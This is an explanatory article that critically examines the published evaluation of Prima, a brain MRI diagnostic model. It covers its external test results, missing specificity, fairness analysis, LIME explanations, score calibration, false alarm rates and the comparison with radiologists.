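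BraTS is a long-running competition in which programs outline brain tumours on MRI. Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues (2021) describe that year's dataset in *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification*. The scans came from institutions in the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and India, and none of the listed contributors worked at the University of Michigan. Pathology confirmed every patient's diagnosis, and the scans were taken before surgery.

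The BraTS scans were taken before surgery, which makes them a better test of tumour detection than the Michigan data in one respect. Many Michigan patients with glioma had already had an operation, so Prima could have inferred the diagnosis from an opening in the skull. However, BraTS contains mainly glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma, which is often several centimetres across when doctors find it. High sensitivity for such tumours doesn't show that Prima would find a small, slow-growing glioma as reliably.

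Metastases are often much smaller than gliomas. A metastasis one centimetre across has a volume of about half a millilitre, while each block into which Prima divides a scan covers about 14 millilitres. This could be one reason Prima missed more metastases, although the threshold for flagging a scan also matters. If Prima flags gliomas more readily than metastases, its sensitivity for glioma will be higher even if it ranks scans equally well for both.

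The two metastasis datasets are easier to compare, because the same classifier head scored both. Prima missed 11.7% of the scans from New York and 18.3% of those from San Francisco. If each test used at least 500 scans, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The tumours may have differed in size, or the available sequences may have suited Prima less well in one dataset. Because sensitivity for the same diagnosis differed by almost 7 percentage points between two American university hospitals, a figure from one dataset is only a rough guide to what another hospital could expect.

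The stroke result is difficult to interpret because Prima scored the scans for "large vessel" stroke, a diagnosis that doesn't match the dataset well. *A large public dataset of annotated clinical MRIs and metadata* (Liu, Leigh and colleagues, 2023) describes the scans, which came from patients admitted to the Johns Hopkins stroke centre between 2009 and 2019. Two specialists sorted the scans by what they could see. They found an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked vessel) on 1,878 scans, bleeding on 540, and no visible stroke on 470. Half of the ischaemic strokes were smaller than 4.3 millilitres, and a quarter were smaller than 1 millilitre, so many of them were probably not large vessel strokes.

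Lyu and colleagues don't say which of these scans they used. *Automatic comprehensive radiological reports for clinical acute stroke MRIs*, another Johns Hopkins study, used the 1,878 ischaemic strokes. Lyu and colleagues probably made a different selection, because no whole number of patients out of either 1,878 or 2,888 gives 89.80%. Their test was easier than the dataset as a whole if they kept only the larger strokes, and harder if they included patients with no visible stroke and counted them as positive.

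### The missing false alarms

A program that flagged every scan as showing a glioma would have a sensitivity of 100% on BraTS, higher than Prima's. Researchers also need to test on scans without the condition, so that they can measure specificity and detect a program that flags everything.

Lyu and colleagues report no specificity for any of the four datasets. Specificity could not have been calculated from BraTS alone, because it contains only patients with tumours. The two metastasis datasets also consist of patients with a known diagnosis. The Johns Hopkins dataset includes 470 scans on which the specialists saw no stroke, but these aren't scans of healthy people. Liu and colleagues explain that most of these patients had a brief interruption of blood flow or a stroke too small to see. The journal article's abstract doesn't give a specificity either; its only measure of diagnostic accuracy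 is the mean AUROC from the Michigan test.

Prima is very unlikely to flag every scan, given its high AUROCs for tumours at Michigan. But the preprints don't state the threshold used in these tests, and with a low threshold Prima could still flag too many scans.

The training method makes this a real possibility. When training the classifier head, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the weight of each positive scan by *w*, the number of scans without the diagnosis divided by the number with it. This stops the model from ignoring rare diseases, but it also pushes the scores up. If the true chance that a scan shows the disease is *p*, the score that minimises the training loss is:

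score = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

If 5% of the training scans show a glioma, *w* is 19. A scan with a 5% chance of showing a glioma then gets a score of 0.50, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.68. With the common default threshold of 0.50, the model would flag every scan that was more likely than average to show a glioma. It would find most tumours but also raise many false alarms. That may be acceptable in a screening tool, but a sensitivity measured this way should be reported with the false alarm rate.

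The images also differed from ordinary hospital scans. According to Baid and colleagues, the BraTS organisers had digitally removed the skull from every image and resampled the images to a uniform resolution. If the missing skull raised Prima's glioma scores, its sensitivity would look just as good. An analysis of which parts of the BraTS images influenced the scores suggests that the tumours mattered, but only a test on healthy brains prepared in the same way would show how many Prima wrongly flags as having glioma.

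The researchers could have estimated specificity from scans they already had. Prima gives all 52 scores for every study, so they could have counted how many of the Johns Hopkins stroke patients it flagged for glioma, or how many of the BraTS patients it flagged for stroke. They also had public scans of people without dementia, which they used in a different experiment. These comparisons would have been imperfect because each dataset has its own sequences and image preparation, but they would have given a first estimate of the false alarm rate outside Michigan.

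The comparison with HLIP by Zhao and colleagues did include healthy brains from public datasets, and the retrained Prima often failed to distinguish them from diseased ones. But the retrained model ran without the trained classifier head, so that result can't be used to determine the missing specificity.

### Where "up to 97.5% accuracy" comes from

The BraTS result is the most likely source of the "up to 97.5% accuracy" in the university's announcement. It rounds to 97.5% and is the highest of the four sensitivities, which would explain "up to". Fromson also writes that Prima "detected" conditions, which fits sensitivity better than the other measures.

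The 97.5% figure doesn't match the best AUROC from the one-year test, which was 98.5% in the first preprint and 99.7% in the later one. In the first preprint, Lyu and colleagues tested only the MRI-only version.

The match is still inconclusive, because the supplementary table of full metrics could contain another 97.5%, such as the highest sensitivity for any condition at Michigan.

If BraTS is the source, the figure means that Prima flags about 975 of every 1,000 patients with a glioma and misses about 25. It doesn't measure how Prima performs on patients without a glioma, who make up the great majority of people having a brain MRI. It also doesn't apply to other diseases. In 1,000 scans like those in the San Francisco dataset, Prima would miss metastases in about 183.

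Fromson's announcement gives the 97.5% figure near the top and soon afterwards mentions the test on more than 30,000 MRI studies and over 50 diagnoses, but not the public datasets. A reader would naturally assume that the figure came from the large Michigan test. Iversen, writing in the trade press, then presented what was probably one tumour result as a claim about neurological disorders in general.

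### Autism and dementia

Lyu and colleagues used three more public datasets for conditions not among Prima's 52 outputs. ABIDE contains scans of people with and without autism, ADNI is a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, and OASIS-1 covers adults of all ages, including older people with dementia. Prima has no autism or dementia score, so they could not test it on these scans without modifying it.

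For each task, the researchers trained a new classifier, a small two-layer network, to separate the groups. They kept Prima's transformers frozen and used them to turn each scan into an embedding, which the classifier took as input. They used five-way cross-validation, dividing the scans into five parts, training the classifier on four and testing it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test set once, then averaged the five results.

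This experiment measures whether Prima's embeddings contain useful information about a condition that Prima was not trained to diagnose. It can't show how well the finished Prima works at another hospital, because the researchers trained and tested the new classifier on scans from the same dataset. A hospital that wanted an autism or dementia score would have to collect labelled scans and train its own classifier.

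The researchers used a better measure here than in the tumour and stroke tests. They reported balanced accuracy, so a classifier that labelled everybody as having dementia would score only 50% in a two-group test. They compared Prima with published models trained for the same tasks and found that it "matched or exceeded" them. In the chart's caption, they made the stronger claim that Prima outperformed them. The chart has bars but no printed values, so readers can't tell exactly how large any advantage was.

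Autism is the harder test of the embeddings. A routine brain MRI of an autistic person usually looks normal to a radiologist, so Prima probably learned little about autism from the radiology reports. Each ABIDE study has only one sequence, and the researchers used only the sequence transformer, so the results don't test the part of Prima that combines sequences.

Dementia is closer to what Prima had already learned. The radiology reports rarely establish whether a patient has Alzheimer's disease, but they often mention atrophy, which is a typical sign of the disease and one of the 52 labels. Age could also help, because OASIS-1 includes young adults and Prima's embeddings contain information about age. A classifier could therefore get many answers right by separating young brains from old ones. Lyu and colleagues don't say whether they limited the comparison to people of similar age.

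Repeat scans are another possible problem, particularly in ADNI, which follows the same people for years. If one person's scans were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have recognised the person instead of the disease. The researchers don't state in the preprints whether they kept all of each person's scans in the same set.

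## Accuracy by patient group and scanner, and inspection of errors

Prima's accuracy hardly varied between groups of Michigan patients. Lyu and colleagues calculated the mean AUROC separately by sex, age, race and several other characteristics. Every result was between 90% and 92%, plus or minus one or two percentage points.

| Grouping | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sex | Female 91%, male 91% |
| Age | Under 34, 34 to 61 and over 61: all 91% |
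| Race | African American 90%, Asian 90%, Caucasian 91% |
| Insurance | Medicare, Medicaid and private: all 91% |
| Home region | Southeast Michigan and other states 91%; the rest of Michigan 90% |
| Population of home county | Smallest counties 90%, then 92%, 91% and 91% |
| Day of scan | Weekday 91%, weekend 91%, holiday 90% |
| Scanner maker | Siemens 90%, Philips 92%, GE 92% |
| Radiologist who wrote the report | Four radiologists: 91%, 92%, 91%, 91% |

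The charts don't show which version of Prima was tested. Most of their values lie between the overall means of MRI-only Prima (90.1%) and context-aware Prima (92.0%).

The researchers included home region and day of scan because these affect how long patients wait for a report. In UM-220K, the odds of waiting seven days were two to five times higher for patients from sparsely populated rural areas than for those from cities. Patients scanned on a weekend were twice as likely to wait three days or more. A fast program could help these patients most, but only if it is as accurate for them as for other patients.

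The gap between Siemens and the other two makers is small but not trivial, since Prima ranks a quarter more pairs in the wrong order at 90% than at 92%. The scanners may not be the cause, because sites within a health system can differ in both their scanners and their patients. For example, if a hospital did most of its trauma scans on one maker's machines, Prima would score lower for that maker even if the images were equally good.

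### The fairness measure

Two groups can have the same AUROC even if Prima misses more disease in one of them at the threshold it uses. Lyu and colleagues therefore also compared sensitivities:

disparity = sensitivity in the group − sensitivity in the study population

If Prima found 85% of the diagnoses in the whole population and 80% in one group, the disparity would be −0.05. The researchers treated 0.1, or 10 percentage points, as the threshold for a clinically significant difference.

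That threshold is loose. If Prima's sensitivity were 85% in the population and 76% in a group, the difference would still count as acceptable, even though Prima would miss 24 of every 100 diagnoses in the group instead of 15, or 60% more.

To estimate the disparity, the researchers randomly drew 200 patients from the group and 200 with matching diagnoses from the study population. They drew with replacement, so the same patient could appear more than once. They calculated the sensitivity for each sample and repeated the procedure 20 times. They then used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values, to check whether the group's 20 sensitivities tended to be lower than the population's.

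The preprint reports only one significant difference, for patients aged 34 to 61 (p < 0.01). The test could detect only lower values, so Prima's sensitivity must have been lower in this group, but the preprint shows the size of the gap only on a chart. The AUROC for these patients is the same as for the other age groups, so Prima may rank them equally well but score too many of those with a condition below the threshold.

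Lyu and colleagues suggest that middle-aged patients have a wider variety of diagnoses than younger or older patients. This explanation is not fully convincing, because they matched the comparison patients by diagnosis. Age itself may play a part, because knowing a patient's age makes childhood tumours and the brain shrinkage of old age easier to guess but helps less in middle age.

The p-value is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. If all 200 patients in a draw had the condition and the sensitivity was 85%, chance would typically shift the measured sensitivity by 2.5 points. Averaging 20 draws reduces this variation enough that a gap of about 2 points would be significant at the 1% level. With 2,000 draws from the same patients, a gap of 0.2 points would be enough.

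They also compared groups defined by more than one characteristic, for example Black women with white men, or women from one region with men from another. Sensitivity and the false positive rate differed by less than 0.1 in all of these comparisons.

### Differences that an average can hide

Each AUROC in the table is an average over many conditions. If Prima's AUROC for brain metastasis were 20 points lower in one group than in the others, that group's mean over 52 conditions would fall by 0.4 points. Rounding to a whole percentage could hide the difference.

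The preprint gives a few results for narrower sets of conditions, but only by sex. For tumours, the AUROC was 92% for women and 91% for men. For strokes it was 90% and 88%, and for childhood conditions 93% and 94%. The margins of error for childhood conditions were 7 to 8 points, so a fairly large difference between girls and boys could have gone unnoticed.

For rare conditions, accuracy can hardly be compared between groups. About 45 scans were expected to show Dandy-Walker malformation, so a group that made up 5% of all scans would have had two or three of them, too few for a useful AUROC.

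Errors in the radiologists' reports could also hide a difference between groups, because the researchers calculated sensitivity from the diagnoses in those reports. If radiologists overlooked more aneurysms in one group of patients, the scans with missed aneurysms would be labelled "no" and left out of the calculation. Prima could then appear equally sensitive in both groups while missing the same aneurysms as the radiologists. The evidence supports the conclusion that average agreement with Michigan's reports was similar across the groups tested, which is narrower than the claim in the journal article's abstract that Prima "demonstrates algorithmic fairness across sensitive groups".

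### Michigan's patient groups and other hospitals

Prima had trained on earlier Michigan scans from both the Upper Peninsula and Detroit. Similar results across groups therefore don't show how it would perform at a hospital whose scans it has never seen, even though patients from the two regions may have little in common medically.

Prima's accuracy may vary more between hospitals than between these groups. In the public datasets, its sensitivity for metastasis was almost 7 points lower in San Francisco than in New York, while the largest gap between the Michigan groups was about 2 points. The comparison is rough because the first gap is in sensitivity for a single diagnosis and the second is in average AUROC.

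NeuroVFM is a clearer example. Kondepudi and colleagues report that its performance was stable across scanner makers, magnet strengths, demographic groups and medical centres within the Michigan system, but it did no better than guessing on the small African dataset. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* suggests that a frozen model with a simple classifier, a design Prima shares, may not adapt well enough to local scanners and patients.

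Luu and Tuchinov (2026) give a possible reason for such failures in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*. They used eight methods to turn each of 4,167 brain images from 17 public datasets into an embedding. They then trained a simple classifier on all but one of the datasets to recognise the sequence type, such as T1 or FLAIR, and tested it on the one left out. All eight methods worked when the training and test images came from the same dataset, but most failed on a new one.

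The researchers traced the failure to the way images within each dataset differed from one another. If an embedding is pictured as a point in space, the change from T1 to FLAIR is a step in some direction. In most of the embeddings, that direction varied between datasets, so the direction a classifier learned from 16 datasets was wrong for the 17th. Subtracting each dataset's average didn't solve the problem, as it would have if each dataset's points had only been shifted as a whole. Four standard methods for removing traces of the source dataset didn't help either.

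Luu and Tuchinov's study shows that a model can work well within each collection it was trained on and still fail on a new one. The study did not test Prima, however, and recognising an MRI sequence is a different task from diagnosing a disease. Prima was also trained on a much larger and more varied collection than a typical public dataset, and it recognised most of the tumours in the public scans.

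### Which parts of a scan influence the score

Lyu and colleagues also examined individual scans to find out what Prima's scores depend on. They used local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), a method that hides parts of an image and measures how the model's score changes.

The researchers gave Prima a single sequence from a study and made 3,000 versions of it, each with a random selection of blocks removed. For every version, they recorded the logit, which is the model's output before conversion to a score between 0 and 1. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

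logit ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here mᵢ is 1 if block i was present and 0 if it was hidden, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ estimates how much block i adds to the logit. If the logit for glioma averages 3 when a block is present and 1 when it is hidden, that block gets a weight of about 2. The researchers gave more influence to versions closer to the original, and ranked the blocks by weight.

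Hiding part of an image can cause errors in a model trained only on complete images. This is less of a problem for Prima because the researchers left out random blocks during its training.

They checked the method on the BraTS glioma scans, because experts had outlined every tumour. For comparison, they also selected blocks at random.

| Blocks considered | At least one in the tumour, LIME | At least one in the tumour, random |
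|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 83.2% | 10.2% |
| Top 2 | 96.8% | 19.6% |
| Top 3 | 98.0% | 27.8% |
| Top 5 | 98.8% | 40.5% |
| Top 10 | 99.6% | 62.1% |

The BraTS 2021 training set includes tumour outlines for 1,251 patients, and the percentages all correspond to whole numbers of patients out of that total. The top-ranked block was therefore in the tumour for 1,041 patients and outside it for 210. For 25 patients, none of the top three blocks was in the tumour.

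The preprint's "Top-3 accuracy" of 98.0% counts a success when at least one of three blocks was in the tumour, so it does not mean that 98% of the highlighted blocks were. The random results show this. A single random block was in the tumour 10.2% of the time, so the chance of at least one hit in three tries is 1 − 0.898³, or about 28%, which matches the table.

These results are good evidence that Prima's glioma score depends on the tumour. They make it unlikely that the high sensitivity on BraTS came mainly from the missing skull or some other feature of the prepared images. But each block covers about 3 by 3 centimetres, so the analysis can't show whether Prima used the tumour's edge, its centre or the swelling around it.

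### Location and reasoning

Lyu and colleagues go further than the evidence when they argue that Prima's predictions are "aligned with clinical reasoning" if the important blocks lie in diseased areas. A radiologist who suspects a glioma looks at the right place and also considers why the lesion is not a metastasis or an abscess. Prima's scores for glioma and metastasis might depend on the same blocks, which would then be in the right place for both diagnoses even though only one was correct.

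A more informative analysis compared which blocks mattered most for different diagnoses on the same scan. In a child with a medulloblastoma, the most important blocks for the tumour score were in the back of the skull, where the tumour was, while those for the enlarged ventricles score were in the ventricles. The researchers found similar differences between a bruise of the brain and the midline shift it caused, and between a metastasis and the swelling around it. This suggests that Prima doesn't just raise several scores whenever any part of the image looks abnormal. However, the researchers present these scans as examples and did not measure how often the pattern occurs.

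Lyu and colleagues also followed three patients over time. One had a low-grade glioma that became malignant seven years after surgery, another had a brain abscess that cleared up after drainage and antibiotics, and a child had a blocked drainage tube that caused fluid to build up. Prima's scores changed with the patients' conditions. In the glioma patient, the highlighted blocks included areas that newly took up contrast agent, a known sign of malignant change. Lyu and colleagues write that Prima used these areas "to predict the progression", but the areas were already visible on the later scan, so Prima detected the change after it had happened.

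LIME can also understate a block's importance because its linear model adds up the effects of separate blocks. If a tumour fills two blocks and either is enough for a high score, hiding one makes no difference while the other remains, so each gets a lower weight than it would alone. LIME analyses one sequence at a time, so it can't show how Prima combines a T2 image with a diffusion image.

The laboratory is more cautious in its paper on Neuro-VL, a model that writes out its reasoning and can display the image areas it gives most attention to. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* warns that these outputs make answers easier to inspect but don't prove that the stated reasons match the model's internal computations. LIME provides somewhat stronger evidence than an attention picture because it measures how a score changes when part of the image is missing. It shows which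 areas affect the score, but not how Prima uses them.

### Withholding whole sequences

When the researchers also withheld either all T2 and FLAIR sequences or all T1 sequences, Prima's AUROC fell by only about three points even for the most affected conditions. Without T1 images, it fell most for low fluid pressure in the skull, which makes the membranes around the brain take up contrast agent.

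The preprint lists the ten most affected conditions for each experiment. Only brain contusion and mass effect are on both lists, which is about the overlap expected between two random lists of ten from 52 conditions. This supports the view that Prima uses different sequences for different diseases, because the lists would probably have more in common if some conditions lost accuracy whenever any images were missing.

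The losses may be small because the remaining sequences show the same lesions, which would be useful for patients who can't have contrast agent. But Prima may also rely partly on indirect signs visible without contrast, such as pressure on nearby tissue or traces of earlier surgery. Repeating the experiment on patients with small, newly found tumours, who have fewer indirect signs, would help to distinguish these explanations.

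### Four published failures

The preprint also shows four cases in which Prima had trouble with a lesion. One patient had a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. Prima recognised it on an ordinary T1 image with contrast but not on a SPACE sequence, a detailed three-dimensional image, of the area around the inner ear. Lyu and colleagues say this was because such sequences are fairly uncommon in UM-220K and the tumour barely stood out from the brain tissue.

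Another patient had a Rathke's cleft cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the pituitary gland. Prima identified it on a T1 image of the whole brain but missed it on a close-up of the pituitary. The researchers attribute the miss to how Prima represents position. It records each block's coordinates in the image rather than its location in the brain, so the same coordinates correspond to a different part of the brain in a close-up. Resizing every image to 256 by 256 pixels may add to the problem, because it makes the pituitary look much larger in a close-up than in a view of the whole head.

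The third patient had a severe head injury with several areas of bleeding and stroke, and Prima located the strokes poorly. The scanner had stored two kinds of diffusion image alternately in one sequence. Lyu and colleagues attribute the error to this alternation, especially when a patient has several problems at once. A fresh stroke is bright on one kind of image and dark on the other. Each of Prima's blocks is four slices deep, so a block from such a sequence would contain both kinds of image, which probably makes the stroke hard to recognise.

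In the last case, blood had collected in a groove on the left side of the brain. Prima found it on a T1 image with contrast but had difficulty on a T2* image, where blood looks dark. The researchers note that dark objects are known to be hard for computer vision to detect. This weakness matters because radiologists use T2* images specifically to look for blood. Prima can use some dark signs, though. Colloid cysts are often dark on T2 images, and Prima ranked them less well when the researchers withheld those images.

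In these four cases Prima failed on single sequences, but it may still have flagged the patients correctly. It normally receives the whole study, and in at least three of the cases it detected the lesion on another sequence. The preprint does not give Prima's scores for these patients' complete studies. All four cases involve real lesions, and the researchers published no similar examples of false alarms, which would have shown what leads Prima to give a healthy brain a high score.

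## What the scores would mean in a clinic

When Prima flags a scan, the doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to have the condition. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is as well as how good the model is. A model with an excellent AUROC for a rare disease can still be wrong about almost every patient it flags.

### False alarms for a rare condition

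The preprint doesn't give Prima's sensitivity and specificity for each diagnosis in the one-year test, so the following example uses invented values of 90% for both.

Dandy-Walker malformation occurs in about 0.15% of the studies in UM-220K. At that rate, about 45 of the 29,435 scans that the preprint counts in the test year would show it, and the model would find 40 of them. It would also flag 10% of the other 29,390 scans, producing 2,939 false alarms. The positive predictive value would be 40 / (40 + 2,939), or 1.3%, so about 1 in 75 flagged patients would have the malformation. On average, the department would get about eight false alarms a day and one correct flag every nine days.

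The same model does much better on common conditions:

| Share of scans with the condition | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 40 | 2,939 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 265 | 2,914 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 2,649 | 2,649 | 50% |

How realistic the 90% values are depends on the AUROC. Suppose that the scores of scans with and without a condition follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart. Then:

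AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. If the threshold is halfway between the two centres, sensitivity and specificity both equal Φ(*d* / 2). For both to be 90%, *d* must be 2.56, which corresponds to an AUROC of 96.5%. At context-aware Prima's mean AUROC of 92.0%, both would be only about 84%, so the example's 90% is too high for a typical condition.

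It is too harsh for Dandy-Walker malformation itself, for which Lyu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 98.5%. Under the same assumption, a threshold that finds 40 of the 45 cases would give about 1,100 false alarms and a positive predictive value of 3.6%. Raising the threshold to reach 99% specificity would cut the false alarms to 294, but the model would find only 35 cases, and almost nine in ten flags would still be wrong. These figures are rough estimates because Prima's real scores may not follow bell curves.

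The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. A radiologist who is about to read the scan anyway can look at the cerebellum and dismiss a wrong flag in seconds. If a stroke team instead comes to the scanner for each flag, every false alarm takes several people away from other patients.

### Fifty-two chances of a false alarm

Prima checks every scan for 52 diagnoses and findings. If its specificity were 90% for each one, a completely normal scan would get about five false flags on average (52 × 0.10).

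Michigan had about 80 scans a day in the test year. If 40% of them were normal, as in UM-220K, Prima would raise almost 170 false flags a day on the normal scans alone. It would need an average specificity of 99.8% per label to reduce this to one false flag for every ten normal scans.

False flags would probably cluster, with many on some scans and none on others, because Prima's scores for related conditions overlap. If errors on the 52 conditions were independent, only about 1 normal scan in 240 would get no flag. Specificity for a condition is measured on all scans without it, and many of those show some other disease. Normal scans may be easier, so they could average well below five false flags each, even with an overall specificity of 90%.

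A hospital could reduce the number further by switching off labels it doesn't need, such as the one for earlier skull surgery, or by setting a stricter threshold for findings that can wait.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Prima's scores look like probabilities, but because of the way Lyu and colleagues trained the classifier head, they probably aren't.

Prima's training loss weights each positive scan by *w*, the ratio of negative to positive scans, which pushes the scores up. UM-220K has 335 studies with Dandy-Walker malformation and 220,812 without it, so *w* is 659. Giving a low score to one patient with the malformation adds as much to the loss as equally large errors on 659 patients without it.

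To see what this does to the scores, take a group of scans that look alike to the model, of which a share *p* have the condition. If the model gives them all the score *s*, their average loss is:

loss = −[w × p × log(s) + (1 − p) × log(1 − s)]

The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to *s* is zero, which happens when:

w × p / s = (1 − p) / (1 − s)

If *b* is the condition's base rate, meaning the share of all training scans that show it, then *w* equals (1 − b) / b. Substituting this and rearranging gives:

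p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [b / (1 − b)]

Each of these fractions gives the odds of something, the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so *p* equals *b*, and the patient is as likely to have the condition as the average patient in the training data. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9. For Dandy-Walker malformation, that raises the risk from 0.15% to only about 1.35%.

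| Score | Risk if the base rate is 0.15% | Risk if it is 1% | Risk if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 1.3% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 50% | 92% |

For the patient to be as likely as not to have a Dandy-Walker malformation, the score would have to be 0.9985.

This affects comparisons between diagnoses, but not the AUROC for a single diagnosis, because a higher score for that diagnosis still means a higher risk. If a patient has a score of 0.9 for Dandy-Walker malformation and 0.6 for a finding that occurs in 10% of scans, the risks are about 1.3% and 14%. A doctor who ranked the diagnoses by score would put these two in the wrong order.

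The patient whose brain abscess cleared up after treatment shows how a score can look high when the risk is low. Lyu and colleagues report that Prima's logit for abscess fell from 5.44 to 0.50, which means the score fell from 0.996 to 0.62. If 0.5% of the training scans showed an abscess, a score of 0.62 would correspond to a risk of only 0.8%, so Prima's answer may have been quite reasonable. But a program that flagged every score above 0.5 would still have reported an abscess after it had gone.

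The formula describes a model that has reached the lowest possible loss, which a real model only approximates. For each diagnosis, the researchers kept the saved version of the classifier head that performed best, but this doesn't guarantee that its scores match the formula. *p* is also the chance that GPT-4 would label the report "yes", which can differ from the chance of disease.

To convert the scores into risks, a hospital could run Prima on its own past scans and count how many patients in each score range had the condition. This would work well for common findings. For a malformation that turns up 45 times in a year of scans, most score ranges would contain too few cases to give a reliable risk.

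### The published calibration plot

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the condition. For example, 90% of patients with a score of 0.9 should have it. Lyu and colleagues describe Prima's outputs as well calibrated. They support this with a plot that divides the scores into ten ranges, each 0.1 wide, and compares the scores in each range with the model's balanced accuracy there.

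Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the group of scans with the condition and the group without it, however rare the condition is, so it is unsuitable for checking a probability. It is also unclear how the researchers applied it within a range. With a threshold of 0.5, a model flags every scan that scores between 0.8 and 0.9. Within that range, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is always 50%.

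The researchers may instead have counted each positive scan more heavily, so that positive and negative scans had equal total weight. Suppose 1,000 scans have a score of 0.9 for Dandy-Walker malformation and, on average, 13.5 of them show it. Counting each positive scan 659 times gives about 8,900 weighted positives and 986.5 negatives, so positives make up 90% of the total. The point for these scans would lie where a well-calibrated model's point should, although only 1.35% of the scans showed the malformation.

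If they made the plot this way, it shows that the classifier head learned to fit the weighted loss. The scores would then be correct probabilities for an imaginary hospital where half of all patients have each condition. A plot of the unweighted share of patients with the condition would show what the scores mean at Michigan.

### Urgency and referral advice

Prima also sorts scans by urgency. Lyu and colleagues trained a separate classifier head on the scan embeddings to rate each scan normal, medium or high. Its priority scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the correct levels (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.70), where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The scores therefore account for about 48% of the variation in urgency (0.69 squared).

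The confidence interval is narrow because the test included so many scans, but a correlation is a poor guide to safety because it doesn't show how many urgent scans Prima would leave at the back of the queue. The researchers report that Prima confused normal and high-priority scans less often than it confused other pairs of levels, which is reassuring because confusing those two is the most dangerous error.

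For referral advice, another classifier head scores how well each scan fits six kinds of neurosurgical care, such as tumour or vascular surgery, and nine kinds of neurological care, such as stroke or epilepsy. The mean AUROC was 85.1% for neurosurgery and 89.1% for neurology.

Prima's urgency and referral scores are not independent evidence that it helps with clinical decisions, because the correct answers came from the same report-derived labels as the diagnoses. If Prima recognises a subdural haematoma, that alone can be enough for it to get the diagnosis, urgency and referral right.

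A table based on diagnoses also leaves out much of what makes a case urgent. The 73-year-old man with lung cancer had a stable metastasis that his doctors already knew about. A patient with a new metastasis and dangerous swelling needs attention sooner, but both scans have the same metastasis label. Prima would have trouble telling whether a lesion is new, because it processes each study without the earlier scans, and the report summaries it learned from left out words such as "stable".

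The table includes referrals to cognitive neurology and epilepsy care, but the 52 labels include no form of dementia and no hippocampal sclerosis, so the researchers presumably based these referrals on less specific findings, such as atrophy. They could have tested the referrals against the specialists patients actually saw, and the urgency levels against how soon doctors treated them.

According to Fromson, Hollon said that Prima can automatically alert doctors to conditions that need immediate attention, such as brain haemorrhages and strokes. Prima sent no alerts in the one-year test, because the researchers ran it on stored scans. MRI-only Prima's average AUROCs for haemorrhage (87.7%) and ischaemia (88.5%) were below its overall mean of 90.1%. Alerts for these conditions would therefore need especially careful testing for missed cases and false alarms.

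Even a good urgency score changes the order in which radiologists read scans but doesn't reduce the number they have to read, so every false alarm makes somebody else wait longer. A trial could measure whether patients with strokes or bleeding got their reports sooner and how much longer the others waited.

### Comparison with radiologists

Lyu and colleagues say expert neuroradiologists are over 94% accurate, citing three sources: a study of how the number of scans read in a shift relates to errors, a study of disagreements between neuroradiologists, and a review of disagreements about CT scans in adults. None of these tested radiologists on Prima's 52 diagnoses.

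For *Quality Control in Neuroradiology*, a study of disagreements, Babiarz and Yousem (2012) had university neuroradiologists review 1,000 earlier examinations together with the original reports. They also cite previous research that found clinically significant errors in 3% to 6% of radiology work. The 94% figure may come from subtracting 6% from 100%.

Reviewers who can see the first report may be more inclined to agree with it. *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015) describes a stricter test, in which eight neuroradiologists read 119 randomly selected CT scans. Two of them read each scan, and neither knew what the other had found. Their readings contradicted each other in 15.1% of cases and differed on the location or severity of a finding in another 9.2%. These disagreements were more common than those reported by hospital programmes in which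 colleagues review each other's work.

When two readings contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so 18 contradictions among 238 readings mean that at least 7.6% of the readings contained an error, which is more than 6%. The sample was small and the scans were CT, so this doesn't give an error rate for brain MRI. But the result does show that a radiologist's measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers look for mistakes.

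Another difference is that the 94% appears to describe whole examinations, each counted as correct if the report has no important error, whereas Prima's AUROC covers one diagnosis at a time. Even converting Prima's scores into yes-or-no answers wouldn't make the figures comparable. If its errors were independent, Prima would get all 52 labels right on only 4% of scans with 94% accuracy on each label, and it would need about 99.9% accuracy on each to get them all right on 94% of scans. Getting every label right would be a stricter standard than the radiologists' in that unimportant errors would count too, but an easier one in that a radiologist also has to notice problems that aren't on any list.

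To compare Prima fairly with radiologists, researchers would give both the same scans and get the correct answers from another source, such as biopsies or a panel of experts. A radiologist's yes-or-no answers give one sensitivity and one specificity. If radiologists found 85% of aneurysms and raised false alarms on 2% of scans without one, researchers could set Prima's threshold to produce the same false alarm rate and see what share of the aneurysms it found. The AUROC doesn't show this share, because it also averages over thresholds that hospitals couldn't use because they produce far too many false alarms.

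Lyu and colleagues did not test radiologists on the same scans, either against Prima or with its help. A study of radiologists using Prima would matter more for the role Hollon proposes, a "co-pilot" for doctors. A radiologist might notice a small lesion because Prima flagged it, or might waste time on false alarms and too readily accept a scan as normal when Prima flagged nothing. Prima's accuracy alone can't show which effect would be stronger.

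### Clinical status

The researchers say Prima is not ready to diagnose patients. They describe their study as "limited to addressing only this initial stage" of the certification pathway that Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed in *The Lancet* in 2025. In the later preprint, they say they aimed only to show that Prima has a foundation of medical knowledge. In its announcement, the university also says the research is at an initial stage of evaluation.

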